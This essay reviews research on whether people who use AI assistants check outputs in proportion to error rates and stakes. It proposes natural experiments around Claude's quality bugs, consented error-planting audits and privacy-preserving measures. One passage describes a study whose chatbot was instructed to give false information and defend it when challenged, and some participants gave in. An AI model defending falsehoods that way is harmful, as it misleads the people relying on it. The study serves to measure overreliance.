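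One experiment gives some idea of how much signals of a model's uncertainty help people decide which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants who saw no indication of the model's uncertainty said they had searched the internet on 57% of the questions it got wrong and 48% of those it got right, a gap that could be due to chance. Those who saw an uncertainty score for each answer reported searching on 53% and 38%, a gap less likely to be due to chance. The larger gap suggests that the score helped people aim their checks, but 15 points and 9 points are too close to prove it.

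The participants without a score still agreed with 82% of the model's right answers and only 47% of its wrong ones. People can evidently reject many errors without choosing well which answers to check, perhaps because checking a wrong answer reveals the error. Researchers should therefore also record what people did after checking.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to analyse such data. It uses signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish correct AI answers from wrong ones and how readily they switch to the AI's answer in general. Its ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and assessing news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgments, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. They were poor at telling when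 the AI was right, and they also followed it too seldom, since it was right 77% of the time overall. Unlike most people who delegate, though, they had their own answer to defend.

In the two-team example, d′, the standard measure of discrimination, is about 1.2 for Team A and 0 for Team B. If researchers could repeat the study as directive use rises, under the calibrated-trust reading people would drop checks mainly where errors had become rare or harmless. Under the overreliance reading, they would also drop checks where errors were still common and costly.

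Such a study would be misleading if experts graded only the outputs that somebody had checked or complained about, because it would leave out the errors nobody noticed. Anthropic has the outputs but seldom learns what happened to them. Employers can see more of the later corrections, but they would have to pay experts to grade a lot of work that nobody had questioned.

### Whether checking rises with the stakes

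A calibrated user should check more as the stakes rise, other things being equal. The best test would therefore compare how much the same person checks the same kind of work done for different purposes, such as translating a menu out of curiosity and translating an allergy notice for a restaurant. Someone who checks by habit would check both equally. Someone who knows the error rate but cares only about their own losses would check the notice more only if they would be held responsible for a mistake. Researchers would therefore need to record who each error would harm and how much.

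Surveys offer a little evidence on this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Respondents could choose several reasons for double-checking AI output. 39% said they did so when the subject was important or high-stakes, and 52% said they did so before sharing information with others.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same team varied whether a chatbot answered a question about gardening, maths or medicine. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever confidence label or sources came with them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that no earlier study it reviewed had varied the subject matter within a single design, a gap this experiment partly fills. But the experiment measured what people thought of an example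 conversation, not whether they checked anything. Most people also know less about medicine than about gardening, so the two subjects differ in more than their stakes.

Money is easier to vary. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

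| With AI advice available | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Right answers | 11% | 16% |
| "I don't know" answers | 2% | 8% |

When people had money at stake but no AI, they said "I don't know" 41% of the time and got 27% of the questions right. So the stakes improved their answers, but not nearly enough.

People who responded weakly to the stakes may have cared about them but misjudged the AI's error rate. When the gain and the loss are equal, answering is better than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time should follow it and almost never abstain. A good study of stakes would therefore ask people what error rate they expected.

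In ordinary use, people may keep their riskiest work away from AI. The high-stakes tasks they do delegate would then be the ones where they have most reason to trust it, so they might check these less than we would expect. Anthropic could estimate the stakes from a conversation, but an employer is more likely to know what a document was for and whether anyone checked it outside the conversation.

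### The same users before and after Claude changes

Following the same accounts across a model release would rule out changes in who uses Claude as an explanation. Calibrated users should check less on tasks where the new model makes fewer mistakes, although they may need time to discover which tasks those are. Overreliant users would also check less on tasks where it had not improved.

Researchers could separate the effect of a new model from that of new features by comparing people who switch to the new model with people who get the same features but keep an older one. However, those who keep the older model may be unusually cautious.

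A fall in quality is a sharper test because calibrated users should start checking more once they have seen enough errors, whereas people who have stopped checking may never notice. Claude's output quality fell in August and September 2025, and Anthropic traced the fall to three faults. The dates below come from Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

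| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Out-of-place characters and code errors appeared in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same fault | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 5 September |

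The requests that went to the wrong servers offer the best natural experiment. A user's carefulness probably had little to do with where their requests went, so Anthropic could compare affected users with unaffected ones. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

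A comparison of users whose requests were misrouted with users whose requests weren't would have to match them by how much they used Claude. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 10 would have an 8% chance of being affected, and someone who sent 100 would have a 55% chance. The faults actually came in clusters, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and this may have made the faults easier to notice.

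The calibrated trust reading would gain support if affected users became less directive than similar unaffected users, then became more directive again after the repair. Anthropic could also check whether affected users account for an unusually large share of the drop in directive use by November. That would help show whether the drop came from users learning from bad experiences or from new features.

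But the episode is a weak test of overreliance. The postmortem gives the share of requests affected, not how much more often Claude was wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so users' failure to notice it is little evidence of carelessness. Other faults, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, were too obvious to show whether users check answers carefully. After Anthropic publicly acknowledged the problem in early September, unaffected users also had reason to be more careful.

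A later episode may offer a better comparison. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. One of them was a bug that lasted from 26 March to 10 April. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude discarded its earlier reasoning on every turn.

People who return after 55 minutes are probably much like people who return after 65, but the bug affected only the second group. Anthropic could compare how often each group ran tests or undid Claude's changes. Interruptions would be less informative, because the bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, which users could notice without checking its work. Anthropic could make the same comparison for an earlier month, in case a longer break changes behaviour by itself.

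### Planting errors with consent

Anthropic's idle-session bug also got past several human and automated code reviews. An employer could plant errors in the AI output its staff use, with their consent, choosing how hard each error is to find and recording how many the staff catch.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes using planted errors to draw calibration curves, which compare how often people rely on AI output with how often it is right. An audit of real work should include errors with different consequences, such as a misspelled heading and a wrong total on an invoice. Calibrated users might let the misspelling through but should usually catch the wrong total if a quick check would reveal it. Overreliant users would often miss both. Trained reviewers could examine the same outputs for as long as the stakes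 justify, to show what a reasonable check would catch.

An auditor would need a large sample of errors to detect a fall in the catch rate. The table shows roughly how many errors would be needed in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a fall, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Fall in the catch rate | Planted errors in each period |
|---|---|
| From 60% to 40% | 95 |
| From 60% to 50% | 385 |
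| From 60% to 55% | 1,530 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that each error is an independent test. In practice, a careful person may catch every error they are given and a careless person none. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed in planning their experiment that differences between people would account for 20% of the variation. If each person gets eight planted errors, this multiplies the required number of errors by 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would then take about 924 errors and 116 people in each period. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated that they needed only 45 people per condition, but they were looking for a much larger effect, comparable to a fall from 60% to 43%.

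The planted errors must also be rare, because a calibrated user should check more if the audit noticeably raises the error rate. At one planted error per 100 outputs, someone who delegates 50 tasks a week would receive eight in 16 weeks. Staff could agree to the audit in advance without knowing which outputs contain errors, and someone outside the team could correct any missed error before the work reached a client. But people who know about an audit will probably be more careful, so the results may overstate the normal catch rate. A comparison between periods works only if the audit increases people's care by about the same amount in both.

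### Prompting checks or making them easier

An AI company could randomly remind some users to check an output, then see what the extra checks find. If those checks were worth the time they took, that would suggest overreliance. More checking alone would not, because people may simply do as they are asked.

Suppose a reminder leads users to make 100 additional checks of 6 minutes each, and each uncaught error wastes an hour. The checks take 600 minutes, so they must catch at least 10 errors to save as much time as they take. Users had been checking too little if the extra checks catch 15 errors, but were right to skip them if they catch only 5.

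The company could also make checking easier, for instance by showing the relevant source passage next to each claim. Both readings predict that people would then check more, because a check that wasn't worth 6 minutes may be worth 2. Researchers should therefore test whether people had been checking too little before by asking whether the additional errors caught would have justified the original 6 minutes.

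Of the types of reminder in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. This could mean that the students ignored the warning or that they already knew ChatGPT makes mistakes. Descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail looked more promising, because people can use them to decide which outputs to check.

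Other aids can reduce checking. One group in Villavicencio's experiment saw a diagram that gave the model's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning. They opened the model's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web less often too. Their accuracy was almost the same (65% and 66%), and they did not finish measurably faster. They may have skipped checks that weren't helping, but with only 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

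People may also misunderstand the aid. One of the eight people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified its answer, so there was no need to verify it again. Someone who believes this would check less because of a misunderstanding, even if the label was accurate.

AI companies are in the best position to run these experiments because they control the interface. They would still need experts to grade a random sample of outputs in each group, because otherwise they would count only the errors that users noticed.

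### Traces outside the chat

Users who check an AI's work outside the chat may leave traces in other programs, such as test runs, reversed changes, edited drafts and opened sources. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much people change AI drafts, whether they click on sources, and whether they eventually achieve what they wanted. For some tasks, such as planning, it may take days or weeks to find out whether they did.

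If trust is calibrated, traces of checking, such as edits and test runs, should become less common mainly where outputs have become reliable, and remain common where errors would do serious harm. But no single trace is a good measure of care. A user can correct a drug dose from 50 mg to 5 mg by deleting one character, or change every sentence of a friendly email to make it formal without checking a fact. Tests may run automatically, without the user deciding to check anything, and a careful reader who finds no errors leaves the text unchanged.

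Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested whether such traces are associated with accepting false information. They asked 77 people from two universities to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. Participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4, instructed to give false information and defend it if challenged. Its summary contained 11 planted errors and its travel advice 20. For those two tasks, the overreliance score was the share of errors that remained in the person's final answer. For the ranking, it depended on how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

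A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed their tests of consistency on separate data, and 18 of those had notably high or low overreliance scores. From these they identified five patterns:

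| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Not seen | Scrolled through the task before starting |
| Returning to the chatbot | Switched windows 3–4 times in 10 seconds | Read its answer, then worked alone |
| Editing | Moved quickly to large blocks of text | Made precise changes |
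| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Not seen |

Measuring checking from transcripts can mislead, because a question in the chat shows that someone had a doubt, but not that they resolved it correctly. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index counts questioning Claude's reasoning as a sign of skilled use. In this experiment, however, some people questioned the chatbot, received a convincing defence of the error and gave in.

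The evidence for the individual patterns is thin. The evidence for hesitation comes from only nine people, and many of the overlapping recordings come from the same person and share one score for the whole task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged copying and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

Anthropic could not measure most of these signs from chat transcripts. A transcript contains follow-up questions, and the website could record pauses and copying, but neither would capture how the person edits the text after pasting it into a document. A browser extension, or a program that contains both the assistant and the document, could record much of this. Claude Code is a promising place to start because Claude edits the files directly, and the project's history may show which changes people later reversed.

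Even with complete logs, researchers would need to test the signs on ordinary work, where errors are much rarer than in the experiment. An audit that planted errors in that work and recorded the same signs would show whether they still accompany missed errors.

### Privacy and aggregate reporting

The most informative data would also be the most intrusive, because it would link a person's conversations to their documents, their mistakes and how carefully they work. Privacy rules already limit what Anthropic can investigate. During the 2025 quality drop, engineers had restricted access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback, which made the faults harder to find. An employer can link more of these records, but its staff may find it hard to refuse and may fear that missing many errors will count against them.

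Researchers don't need to see most of this material. The main features in Liu's experiment were counts, lengths and timings, such as the number of characters pasted. Software could calculate these on the user's computer and discard the text. Someone would have to read the outputs to grade them, but an employer could do that internally, using a small sample from people who had agreed.

For each type of task, level of stakes and period, the employer could then publish four counts: wrong outputs checked, wrong outputs unchecked, right outputs checked and right outputs unchecked. These would be enough to distinguish Team A from Team B without identifying anyone's work. The employer could add a little random noise to the counts to protect individuals further. An error of 3 either way would hardly matter when comparing 70 with 30, but it could badly distort a count of 4, so small categories would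 have to be merged or left out.

Totals like these can hide changes in individual behaviour. If half of a company's staff stop checking and the other half start, the overall rate stays the same. Software would have to calculate each person's change before combining the results, and the employer would have to plan for this before deleting the individual records.
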